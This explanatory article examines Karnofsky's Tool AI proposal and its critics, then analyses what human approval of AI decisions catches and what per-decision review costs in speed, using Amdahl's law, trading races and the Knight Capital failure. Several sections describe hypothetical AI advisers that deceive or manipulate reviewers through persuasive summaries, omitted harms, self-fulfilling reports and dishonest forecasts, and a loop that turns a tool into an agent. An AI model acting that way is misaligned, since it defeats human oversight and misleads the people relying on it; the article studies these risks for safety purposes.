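# Tool AI and the objection that human checking of every decision is too slow

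## What Tool AI is and why it was proposed

Tool AI is a proposed design for advanced artificial intelligence in which the system computes and displays options or answers and leaves every action to a person. An Agent AI, by contrast, carries out the actions it selects. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed the proposal in 2011 and 2012 as a safer form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that would match or surpass people at every kind of intellectual work. According to the *Tool AI* entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the early debate took place, Karnofsky coined the term. It was still in use in 2023, when forum members discussed an essay in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued for tool AI and for a ban on "executive AI".

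### The dispute behind the proposal

The idea of Tool AI came out of an argument about a charity, the Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute held that an AGI would probably act to maximize a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. It argued that if the rule were even slightly wrong, a sufficiently capable machine would reshape the world to raise the score, and people would be unable to stop it. The institute therefore wanted to work out in advance a utility function that would be safe to maximize, and it called a system with such a function "Friendly". Donors kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute, and Karnofsky did most of the evaluation.

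On 10 May 2011 Karnofsky spoke by telephone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute. They later published an edited transcript and the six weeks of emails that followed (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky asked why a computer able to calculate the results of different actions could not simply report them. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself had to be safe, because a powerful program might convert the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or test its answer. Karnofsky replied by email with a two-line program. One line predicts the result of a hypothetical action from a set of data, and the other prints the prediction. He could not see why such a program would need any special protective mechanism.

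Karnofsky (2012) set out the full case a year later, in a long critique of the institute posted to LessWrong. He wrote that even if the institute had a formal argument for the Friendliness of its machine, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked that argument, he would still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. He admitted he had no tight argument for the figure. He worried that the proof might rest on a faulty definition of safety, or that the machine's picture of the world might contain an error that came to light only after the machine had changed a great deal. Both worries reflected his general view that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, and switching on an all-powerful agent allows no trial run.

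Users can give a tool as many trial runs as they want. They can read its recommendations, try some, and correct the program before anything irreversible happens. Karnofsky left open the possibility of building agents later. He thought a tool could help people design a safe one by letting them test a proposed utility function before giving it to a machine that acts.

### One calculation, two endings

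Karnofsky's usual example was Google Maps. The software considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The driver can print that route, send it to a phone, or change the settings to see another. The software is far better than the driver at planning routes, but the car moves only when the driver drives it. In 2011 he imagined an AGI with the same kind of interface. The user would state a goal, and the AGI would return instructions along with ways to visualize the intermediate and final results. The user could then add constraints and ask again.

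The 2012 critique explains the difference between a tool and an agent in two steps. In the first step, both use data D to find the action A that would maximize some parameter P. For the driver, D is the road map and current traffic, A is a route, and P could be negative travel time, so that the fastest route scores highest. In the second step, the agent executes A, while the tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions also score well.

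Karnofsky had already written the tool out as pseudocode, a sketch of a program in no particular programming language, in an email to Tallinn of 18 May 2011. With simpler names, it runs as follows:

```
score = scoring_rule(what the user asked for)
best = none
for each action in the list of actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if best is none, or score(outcome) beats the best score so far:
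        best = action
report(best)
```

The first line turns a request into a scoring rule, and Karnofsky assumed that the program would interpret requests about as well as a person does. The loop then predicts the outcome of each candidate action, scores it and keeps the action with the highest score. The data and the list of actions are fixed, so the program does not gather information on its own, though it can recommend gathering more if that would help. The last line opens a display that breaks the best action into parts and shows predictions for different dates and under different assumptions. Changing that line to `execute(best)` would turn the program into an agent.

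Karnofsky thought `predict` was the only part that had to do anything people and computers could not already do. He asked Tallinn which part worried him, and Tallinn named `predict`. Tallinn later compared it to a rug with all the potential problems swept under it. He argued that a function able to forecast the results of any action must contain most of what makes an AGI powerful, and that it is hard to show that running it has no side effects. Karnofsky answered that people estimate the consequences of actions all the time without performing them, and that he saw no reason why a computer doing the same calculations should interfere with the world.

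Tallinn and Karnofsky never settled the matter. Tallinn listed three conditions that would all have to hold for the institute's work to lose its value: the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, its calculations would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI, even though it would be powerful enough for that. He put the probability of all three below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky accepted the list as close to his own position, though he would have worded it more kindly.

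### Why he expected no deception

The proposal depends on being able to separate the last line of that program from the lines before it. If programmers can write the scoring as a distinct step, they can choose to have the program display the results next. Karnofsky believed that nearly all software of the time allowed this separation. Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, spoke its answers on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its top candidates with a score beside each. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence in general works by considering possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out.

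He allowed for exceptions. Someone might reach AGI by copying a human mind into software without understanding how it works, and then there would be no way to separate working out an action from carrying it out. But nobody could write a carefully designed utility function into such a copy either, so the exception was as much a problem for the institute's plan as for his own. Others had told him that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. He doubted both claims. He thought a tool could help with self-improvement that stopped after a set number of rounds and produced another tool.

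Karnofsky expected the tool to be honest because of the same separation. An agent that pursues a goal in the world can have a motive to mislead people, since what they believe affects whether it reaches the goal. The tool uses P only to rank the options. The display step follows its own instructions whatever the ranking is, and nothing in the program works out which message would lead the user to act in ways that raise P. Karnofsky called it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" anything.

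He did expect mistakes. A tool might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but a person could see that option on the screen. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) gives the example of a system that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans. One is to kill everybody, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A person reading both could easily choose between them, whereas an agent that scored the first plan higher would carry it out.

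Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, objected in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that explaining a superhuman plan to a person is itself a difficult and hazardous piece of engineering. Karnofsky's response, in a comment under the reply, made clearer how much the argument requires of the display step. He described a program based on AIXI, a mathematical description of an idealized agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. The program would compute the best policy by Hutter's equation, print it in readable form, and answer questions about its effects, but it would contain no procedure for carrying it out. People would study the output, adjust the program if the policy looked destructive, and carry out an acceptable policy by other means. Karnofsky specified that the printing and answering must use fixed algorithms that no utility function drives. Without that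 condition, the argument that the program would be honest fails. If designers tune the explanations to win the user's approval, the display step has a goal of its own, and misleading the user may be a good way to achieve it.

Separability also has a drawback, which Tallinn pointed out in 2011. A short "master" program could turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the best next action and then performing that action. Karnofsky conceded that such a program would probably, though not definitely, be easy to add. He also conceded that the tool would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, and he worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about the machine itself. The design protects against a machine that acts on a faulty goal, but not against a malicious owner.

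By 2016 Karnofsky had grown less sure that builders could keep the two steps apart. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written when he was helping to run the grant-making organization, he pointed to progress in deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, and in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. He thought that with reinforcement learning an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and that both techniques made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its output. A system that has learned its moves through rewards need not contain a readable list of scored alternatives. Karnofsky still saw some potential in tools, but he now saw a greater risk that the approach would be infeasible.

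### Tools and oracles

People often treat Tool AI as the same idea as Oracle AI, an older idea that it closely resembles. The 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. From the outside, a tool also fits that definition. Karnofsky himself used the oracle label in a 2011 phone call, and in a later email he described his Google Maps AGI as a form of oracle.

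In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles by their internal workings. A tool, as he defined it, has no overarching goal, while an oracle has goals in both of the versions he had encountered. In one, the machine's goals conflict with human ones, and people keep it in a "box", cut off from the world, and try to force useful answers out of it. In the other, its designers have given it a utility function that makes it "wish" to answer helpfully, which Karnofsky thought would be about as hard to get right as Friendliness. Safety then depends on containing the oracle's goals or on having chosen them well.

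Tallinn and Yudkowsky doubted his view that a very capable question-answering machine could lack goals. Whether it has goals makes little difference to the speed of decisions, because with either an oracle or a tool, a person has to read the answer and act on it before anything happens.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is *in the loop* when the machine cannot act until that person approves, and *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. If the person does nothing, perhaps because of a phone call, the action waits in the first case and goes ahead in the second. A driver following directions on a screen is in the loop at every junction, while a driver ready to grab the wheel of a self-driving car is on the loop.

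Karnofsky's design is stricter than the first phrase requires, since a pure tool cannot act even after someone approves. A looser arrangement, per-decision review, lets the machine act but requires a person, the reviewer, to approve each decision before it takes effect. For instance, an assistant program drafts a payment and sends it only after the account holder presses a button. This arrangement keeps human consent to every act but loses the protection of a program with no code for acting.

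As early as May 2011, Tallinn suggested to Karnofsky that groups running rival systems would be under strong pressure to cut the time their machines spent waiting for the next human interaction. The standard objection, which Gwern Branwen sets out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is that the person becomes the slowest step as the machine improves, and checking its decisions loses the speed that made it worth having, so that anyone who stops checking outcompetes those who continue.

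## What a person's approval adds to safety and what it can miss

A person's approval adds to safety only if it catches bad decisions. If it caught none, its slowness would be reason enough to drop it. How many it catches depends on what the machine shows the person and whether the person can judge it.

### One proposal, from search to veto

Suppose a city's water company asks a tool for the cheapest way to reduce leakage from its pipes. The tool uses the company's maps and meter readings to search through possible measures, and scores each one by the water it would save per dollar. Lowering the pressure across the whole network every night scores highest. The tool displays this plan with its predicted effects and the next-best options. An engineer reads the display, compares the plan with the others, and approves or rejects it.

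The search guards against overlooking a good measure, provided it is among the candidates. The scoring weeds out plans that cost too much or save too little, because the rule counts cost and savings. Neither step can catch a harm that the rule leaves out. Fire hydrants need pressure at night too, but if the rule omits them, the plan still ranks first however little water reaches the fire brigade.

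The engineer can first spot that harm in the explanation. If it shows the predicted pressure on each street, she can see that the hydrants on the hill would run almost dry. Understanding the plan also lets her catch factual errors, such as data that still include a reservoir the company demolished last year. By comparing plans, she can catch a bad ranking, since replacing the oldest mains may save nearly as much water without reducing pressure at the hydrants. She can then veto the plan on suspicion alone and send the program back for another search.

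Without the check, the program would search and score as before, but the company would lose every correction that depends on knowledge the program lacks, as well as the chance to discover that the scoring rule is wrong. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong thought his tool for preventing suffering would more likely list dozens of ways to kill or lobotomize everyone, perhaps without ever reaching a cure. Even that list would be useful, because it would show the programmers that the machine was not searching for what they meant.

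People can also veto a plan after it has begun. Armstrong imagines a plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, and so on. An agent could carry it out itself, but people following a tool's instructions would grow suspicious after a death or two and stop, even if the tool had disguised the purpose of each step. The check therefore protects well against plans whose harm shows early, but poorly against plans that look good until it is too late to stop.

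### Yudkowsky's four unexplained components

In his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky argued that the proposal sounds safe mainly because Karnofsky described it in everyday English. He called four components of the Google Maps AGI "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work. The program has to understand what the user wants, model the world well enough to predict what an action would do, find a good plan without examining every possible one, and explain that plan to the user.

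Karnofsky's sketch of the program skipped the planning problem by looping through every possible action, which even a route planner does not do. Yudkowsky said he would start a route planner with A*, a standard search method that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which routes to extend. If that proved too slow, he would switch to a faster variant that guarantees only that the route is within a known factor of the best. He expected a program that plans across every field to also find good plans rather than the best ones, and which plans it found would depend partly on what its search method could easily generate. The reviewer can compare only the plans that the search found.

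The reviewer knows those plans only through the explanation. Yudkowsky's first example was Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its advice is to move a pawn or lose the game, and the explanation is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a position that an algorithm has rated. In his other example, the machine prints a DNA sequence with a prediction that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People cannot work out for themselves that the protein will fold into the predicted shape.

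The user has to trust both answers, but the protein is easier to check. A laboratory can make it, measure its shape and test it on cells, which would probably reveal a false prediction before any patient received the protein. This is the kind of trial run Karnofsky wanted. The safety comes from the experiment, and very little comes from a person reading and approving the report.

Requiring that plans be understandable does not always make them safe to review. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine outputs a report stating that the patient will soon die, unavoidably, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will respond by committing suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The patient understands every word, but the harm comes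 from reading the report, so the right to veto the next step is no protection.

The example assumes a program that chooses its reports by their effect on the user. Yudkowsky thought every simple way of scoring that effect would go wrong. If the program scores the accuracy of its predictions, it may make self-fulfilling prophecies, as this one did. If it scores how good the outcome is, it may give a false report that leads the user to a good outcome. If it scores the user's happiness, it may persuade the user to take drugs.

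Karnofsky's condition that a fixed algorithm must do the printing and answering would rule out all of these, but Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed algorithm could do the job. He pointed out that a question about a plan's effects is really a question about the effects the asker cares about. He imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A machine without the information that people value music might not count the loss as an effect. It might also offer to free up computer storage without mentioning that this means overwriting everyone's music. A display that listed every physical consequence would include the music, but it would be too long for anyone to read in full.

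Karnofsky replied that ordinary software has solved this problem many times. He couldn't make sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the map on the screen shows him where the route goes and roughly why. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar competition in recommending films. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky hadn't looked into it, but he suspected that its builders had good interfaces for working that out.

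Google Maps is a favorable example for Karnofsky because drivers care about a few things in a route, and a map can show nearly all of them. A plan for a hospital or a national economy affects far more things that people care about, and the display's designers would have to anticipate all of them.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a good deal about what is gained when a human "approves a suggestion" from an AI, but had not made much progress in stating it precisely.

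### The summary that leaves something out

Armstrong saw the summary as nearly the whole problem. A very capable machine's best plan for ending suffering could be to kill everyone, but it would read as a string of ordinary instructions, such as funding a certain laboratory, running a certain algorithm and emailing a certain politician. Nobody could tell from the steps where they led, so the reviewer would have to judge the plan by its summary. The water company's engineer would be in the same position if her display showed only the money saved, the water saved and the number of expected complaints. She could approve a plan that left the hydrants dry even if all three figures were correct.

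The designers therefore need a rule for what counts as a good summary. They could go by people's reactions, for instance by whether people in the future would agree that the summary was good. Armstrong objected that a plan to lobotomize everyone, summarized as a cure, might pass that test, because nobody would be left in a state to disagree. The designers could instead define a good summary objectively, by what it has to cover. If the definition misses something, such as human autonomy or the value of dealing with genuine equals, the machine will suppress it. In Armstrong's view, the rule for summaries does the job of the Friendly utility function and is just as dangerous to get wrong.

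People cannot find the right rule for summarizing plans by picking the best sample summary, because they do not know what the underlying plans would do. They could train the machine on small problems whose answers they know, but a machine that summarizes those well might still badly summarize plans that affect the whole species. They could also spot-check, which Armstrong thought would leave people better off than with a free agent, though he gave it little weight as a security measure.

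He also thought the veto could backfire. If people stop the plans they dislike, a plan can succeed only if they never want to stop it, or want to only when it is too late. A program searching for successful plans will favor ones that people find seductive, whether or not they are good. Commenters under his post noticed that this depends on how the program scores a plan. The reader's reaction affects the score only if the program predicts the results of showing people the plan, rather than the results of people carrying it out.

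### Advice that gains nothing from being accepted

K. Eric Drexler built a reply to the worry about manipulation on the same distinction. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasted advice that aims at a result with advice that aims at a result *given that the client accepts it*. Let m be the message the adviser sends, p(m) the probability that the client follows the plan after reading it, and V the value of the outcome by the adviser's scoring rule. An adviser that aims at results will choose the message with the highest expected value:

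```
E[V | m] = p(m) × E[V | plan followed] + (1 − p(m)) × E[V | plan not followed]
```

Whenever following the plan scores higher than not following it, the expected score rises with p(m), so a more persuasive message scores higher than a more truthful one. Suppose lowering the water pressure scores 10 and doing nothing scores 0. If a message that mentions the hydrants persuades the engineer half the time, its expected score is 5. If a message that leaves them out persuades her nine times in ten, its expected score is 9.

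Drexler instead proposes scoring only `E[V | plan followed]`. This score does not depend on the probability of acceptance, because the expected value of an outcome, given an action, is the same however likely the action is. Both messages now score 10, so the adviser gains nothing by hiding the hydrants. Drexler did not claim that the argument was new.

The argument assumes that the value of following the plan does not depend on the wording of the message, but Viliam_Bur's patient dies because of the wording. The adviser also loses a motive for hiding the hydrants but gains no reason to bring them up, so someone still has to design a display that shows them. And if the scoring rule is wrong, the adviser will honestly recommend a bad plan. Drexler accepted this, and wrote that avoiding such plans depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment.

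He suggested that clients ask for a set of options with the projected costs, benefits and risks of each. The program can discard any option if another is better in some respect and at least as good in all others. It needs no formula for trading money against safety, because the client makes that choice. The water company's options would include lower pressure and new mains, and the engineer would decide how much working hydrants are worth.

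A menu helps only if its forecasts are honest, and rewarding an adviser for accuracy does not guarantee that. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains why with an example from Othman and Sandholm. A client choosing between two actions wants an outcome that has a 50% chance under action 1 and a 25% chance under action 2. The adviser forecasts both chances, and the client takes the action with the better forecast. The adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. These scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

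| | Forecast for action 1 | Forecast for action 2 | Client takes | Adviser's expected score | Client's true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest adviser | 50% | 25% | action 1 | −0.69 | 50% |
| Dishonest adviser | 20% | 25% | action 2 | −0.56 | 25% |

The dishonest adviser scores better because the result of action 2 is easier to predict. Nobody tests the false forecast about action 1, since the client never takes that action. Othman and Sandholm proved that when a single adviser serves a client who always takes the best-looking action, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this.

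One solution is to reward the adviser according to how much the client values the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that this is enough to align their interests. But then someone has to write down the client's values, which the menu was supposed to make unnecessary. Hudson instead uses two or more advisers and scores each by how far its accuracy exceeds the average of the others. Steering the client to a more predictable action raises every adviser's accuracy, so none gains an advantage from it. Hudson proved that under this rule the client ends up with the best action whenever no adviser can improve its score by changing only its own forecasts. The basic proof assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities, and the supporting experiments used a toy environment.

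Even a good scoring rule helps only if developers adopt it. Drexler warned that if developers compete and measure success by demand, the most popular systems may be the most seductive, like news stories that attract attention whether or not they are true. He expected competition to favor systems that manipulate people's choices unless there was strong pressure against it, and he thought this was already happening. A company could require a person to approve every decision and still sell a system that is mainly good at getting that person to agree.

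### When checking is easier than finding

None of these arguments would matter much if the reviewer could find out independently whether the machine's answer was right. That is easy for some tasks. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some claims are much harder to check than to make. For example, Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a sentence, but testing it would take years. Preparation can speed up checking. Reading someone else's code for errors is slow, but a good set of tests written in advance can check any number of programs quickly.

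Experiments with human reviewers suggest that this difference decides whether explanations help. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) compiles 29 results from studies in which a machine gave advice with an explanation and a person made the final decision. The explanation let the person verify the answer in five of the 29, and in all five the person and machine together did better than either alone. The pair did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three people had done equally well with only the machine's answer and its stated confidence. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the studies' results were already known, so the split may be less clean than it looks.

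In one of the five successes, the machine labelled mazes as solvable or not and highlighted the path. A person can trace a path much faster than they can search the maze, and can see at once where it crosses a wall. A bad path does not prove that no good one exists, but it shows the person which mazes need more work. Most of the failures used explanations that marked the words or figures that had most influenced the machine, as in studies of detecting fake reviews or predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. These explanations describe how the machine reached its answer, but the answer can still be wrong. Fok and Weld thought it naive to call the person's role meaningful oversight when the machine is better than the person and the explanation mainly persuades people to trust it.

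The maze study, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), also tested whether people choose to accept wrong advice by weighing the work of checking it against the ease of going along. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On harder mazes, where checking the path saved a lot of work, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. The effect was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also relied less on wrong advice when accuracy earned them more money.

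In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Either way, they failed to override about three in five wrong recommendations. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), highlights a large experiment with language models in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources they could look up.

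Researchers disagree about how many important tasks resemble the maze. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth argued that people think checking is easy because they think of problems chosen for being easy to check. As a counterexample, he noted that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A commenter replied that a reviewer need not accept every correct answer. If it is unclear whether a program stops, the reviewer can send it back and ask for a clearer one. The objection to this was that an author who is trying to deceive will look for a program that seems clear but is not. The commenter thought that even then it would be easy to confirm a flaw once someone had pointed it out, which is an argument for using a second machine to look for flaws.

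In *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky went further. He argued that people cannot inspect an AGI's output and tell whether its effects will be good, because the output passes through the whole of the real world before it has those effects. If people could follow every effect of a plan in advance, the machine would have to be much weaker than people in that field. He concluded that people could not check any output powerful enough to save the world before acting on it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that in practical research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field.

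Christiano and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different outputs. Christiano's claim fits a chip design or a physical theory, which people can test before much depends on it. Yudkowsky's claim fits a plan that acts on the whole world at once, which people can fully test only by carrying it out. A machine can produce both kinds of output, so the value of a person's approval varies from one decision to the next, even with the same machine and reviewer.

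Approval is a safeguard when the reviewer can test the claim that matters with much less effort than it took to find the answer, without relying on the machine's own account, and while there is still time to stop. The water company's engineer can run such a test by lowering the pressure in one district for one night and opening a hydrant, though a tired reviewer may skip it. If the same program proposed a thirty-year plan for the region's farms, rivers and towns, she would have little to go on except its summary, and her approval would show only that the summary had persuaded her.

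## How much time a check of every decision costs

If a person reviews every decision, each one takes the machine's time plus the reviewer's, and a faster machine shortens only the machine's part. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, makes the standard objection precise by showing how much the reviewer's unchanged time limits the overall speed.

### Amdahl's law

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented the argument in 1967, when engineers hoped to speed up computers by adding processors. Extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time, so the parts that must run in order take as long as before. The same reasoning applies to any process in which one part gets faster and the rest does not.

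Suppose a process takes time T. A fraction p of that time goes to the part that engineers can speed up, and the remaining 1 − p goes to everything else. If they make their part s times faster, the process takes:

```
new time = (1 − p) × T + p × T / s
```

Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up, and T cancels out:

```
speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)
```

As s grows, p / s approaches zero, so the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − p) and can never exceed it.

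In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen applied the law to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell securities within tiny fractions of a second. If a person overseeing the program accounts for half the latency of each decision, then 1 − p is one half, and no improvement to the program can more than double its speed. Making the program ten times faster speeds up decisions 1.8 times, and making it a thousand times faster still gives slightly less than 2. (Branwen also wrote that eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by at most 10%. The correct figure is 11%, because the same work now takes 90% of the time, and 1 / 0.9 is 1.11.)

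At the start, the person accounts for half the latency, so removing the person would double the speed. Once the program is ten times faster, the person accounts for 91% of the remaining latency, and removing the person would multiply the speed by 11. Branwen therefore expected the gain from replacing people to grow as AI improves, until it might justify a replacement that is worse than a person in many other ways.

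*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to work that people share with AI agents. The agents take the place of the processors, and the slow part is the work that is new enough to need human thought. If that part is a tenth of the total, even an unlimited number of agents can make the work at most ten times faster. Better agents reduce the human effort in this model, but the effort still grows at least in proportion to the size of the job. The simulations show the consequences of these assumptions but do not test them on real projects. Per-decision review is stricter than the model's arrangement because it takes a person's time for routine decisions as well as new ones.

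### A job of 1,000 decisions

Suppose a job consists of 1,000 decisions, each of which depends on the one before. The AI takes 0.5 seconds to propose each decision, and the reviewer takes 30 seconds to check it. A person working without AI would take 120 seconds per decision.

| Who does the job | Time per decision | Time for 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.5 seconds | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
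| Machine and reviewer | 30.5 seconds | 8 hours 28 minutes |
| Infinitely fast machine and reviewer | 30 seconds | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Person alone | 120 seconds | 33 hours 20 minutes |

The check makes the job take 61 times as long. An infinitely fast machine would save 500 of the 30,500 seconds, or 1.6%. Clearer explanations that halved the review time would save more than four hours. Once a job has a reviewer, its designers gain much more by making proposals easier to check than by making the machine faster.

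With m for the machine's time per decision and r for the reviewer's, the general rule is:

```
checked time / unchecked time = (m + r) / m = 1 + r / m
```

If the machine became ten times faster, the ratio would rise from 61 to 601, even though the checked job would get slightly shorter. The check would take as long as before, but the unchecked job would take a tenth of the time.

The reviewer and the machine together still finish almost four times faster than a person working alone, who would need more than four eight-hour days. A company choosing between this tool and no AI should use the tool, but it would be 61 times slower than a rival that runs the same machine unchecked.

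These figures assume that the reviewer approves every proposal. Suppose she rejects one in ten and makes those decisions herself, at 120 seconds each. The average rises to 42.5 seconds per decision, and the job takes 11 hours 48 minutes. She would have to reject about three in four before working without the machine became faster. The machine also saves time only if checking is quicker than deciding. If she had to redo each decision in full to check it, she would need 120.5 seconds with the machine and 120 without it.

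No one reviews proposals for eight and a half hours without a break, and latency includes the time a proposal waits for a reviewer. If the machine makes a proposal just after the reviewer goes home at five, and she returns at nine the next morning, a 30-second check delays that decision by 16 hours.

### Latency and throughput

People who call review too slow may mean any of three things. Review adds latency, so each decision takes longer to get from proposal to execution. It can also limit throughput, the number of decisions completed in a given time. And it can rule out actions that have to happen faster than a person can react. Hiring more reviewers solves the throughput problem but does not shorten each check.

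The machine in the example makes two proposals a second, and one reviewer can check two a minute, so sixty reviewers could keep up with it. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are independent, such as whether to pay each of 1,000 unrelated insurance claims. The machine finishes the last proposal after 500 seconds, and a reviewer approves it 30 seconds later. The batch therefore takes 8 minutes 50 seconds, which is 30 seconds longer than it would take without checking. The reviewers still do 8 hours 20 minutes of work in total, so the company's main cost for checking is their wages.

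If each decision depends on the one before, 59 of the 60 reviewers have nothing to do. A program tracking down a software fault, for instance, chooses each test based on the result of the last. It cannot propose the second test until somebody has approved the first and the program has run it. The job takes eight and a half hours no matter how many reviewers the company hires.

The company can keep everyone busy by running many such jobs at once. With 61 jobs and 60 reviewers, the machine works on one job while people check proposals from the other 60. All 61 jobs finish after about eight and a half hours. An unchecked machine doing the jobs one after another would take about as long, so throughput is the same. But it would finish the first job after 8 minutes 20 seconds, which matters to a customer waiting for that one answer. *The Novelty Bottleneck* uses Gustafson's law, a counterpart to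 Amdahl's, to argue that extra agents can let people take on more routine work in the same time, even when they don't help people finish a fixed piece of work sooner.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which business agents can work on other tasks or plan alternatives while they wait for a person to approve a risky action. The system saves the action with all its details and sends a request to the right person. When that person approves, the system resumes the action where it stopped. The action itself still has to wait, and so does everything that depends on its result.

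Sixty reviewers are enough only if the proposals arrive evenly. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) used more than a year of market data updates from CME, a Chicago-based futures exchange, to simulate a program that needs 32 millionths of a second to process each packet. About one packet in a hundred took more than four times that long, because packets arrived in clusters and had to queue. The delays were much smaller when the same number of packets arrived at independent random times. Proposals would queue for human reviewers for the same reason, so a company that wanted quick approvals would need extra reviewers who are idle much of the time.

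The company would also have to hire more reviewers whenever the machine improved. If the machine needed only 0.05 seconds per proposal, the company would need 600 reviewers to keep up. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the share of machine actions people can verify will fall toward zero, because AI labor expands like an industrial product while oversight depends on human time and skill. Even so, the number of actions people check could keep rising, and the decisions that matter most might still be few enough to check.

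### Reactions faster than a person's

Some decisions lose their value before anyone can read them. When a share's price changes on one exchange, offers at the old price may remain on another for a moment. Trading firms race to accept those offers, while the firms that made them race to cancel. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The messages included failed attempts to trade or cancel, which ordinary market data leave out, so the researchers could see who lost each race as well as who won.

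Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the exchange. The races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in those shares. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, or millionths of a second. The average race was worth about £2, but they estimated the total at stake in the world's stock markets at around $5 billion a year.

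*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) reports that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realize that her king is in checkmate. That is 65,000 times as long as a winning margin of 10 microseconds. The paper also reports that the statistical pattern of sudden price crashes and spikes changes once it includes events shorter than human reaction times. A trader as quick as a grandmaster could not approve or veto anything during such an event.

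These figures suggest that Branwen's example understates the human overseer's speed disadvantage. In one configuration that Maciejewski measured, a working trading system typically needed about one microsecond to update its record of the orders on the market. If the system took ten microseconds for the whole decision and the person took 650 milliseconds, the person would account for more than 99.99% of the total time. A firm that required approval for each order would have to give up these races and trade in a slower way.

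### Knight Capital and automatic limits

Firms that remove people from individual trades can lose money quickly. Branwen cites Knight Capital, an American broker that lost more than $460 million after a software error on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had installed new code on the servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once activated that function. When trading opened, orders with the switch turned on started the old function on the eighth server. It kept sending orders even after the customers' orders were filled, because Knight had moved the code that counted the shares in 2005 and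 had not tested the function again.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight's staff were on the loop, since they could watch the system and intervene. Senior employees noticed large positions building up when the market opened. But their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The system kept trading while engineers looked for the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too.

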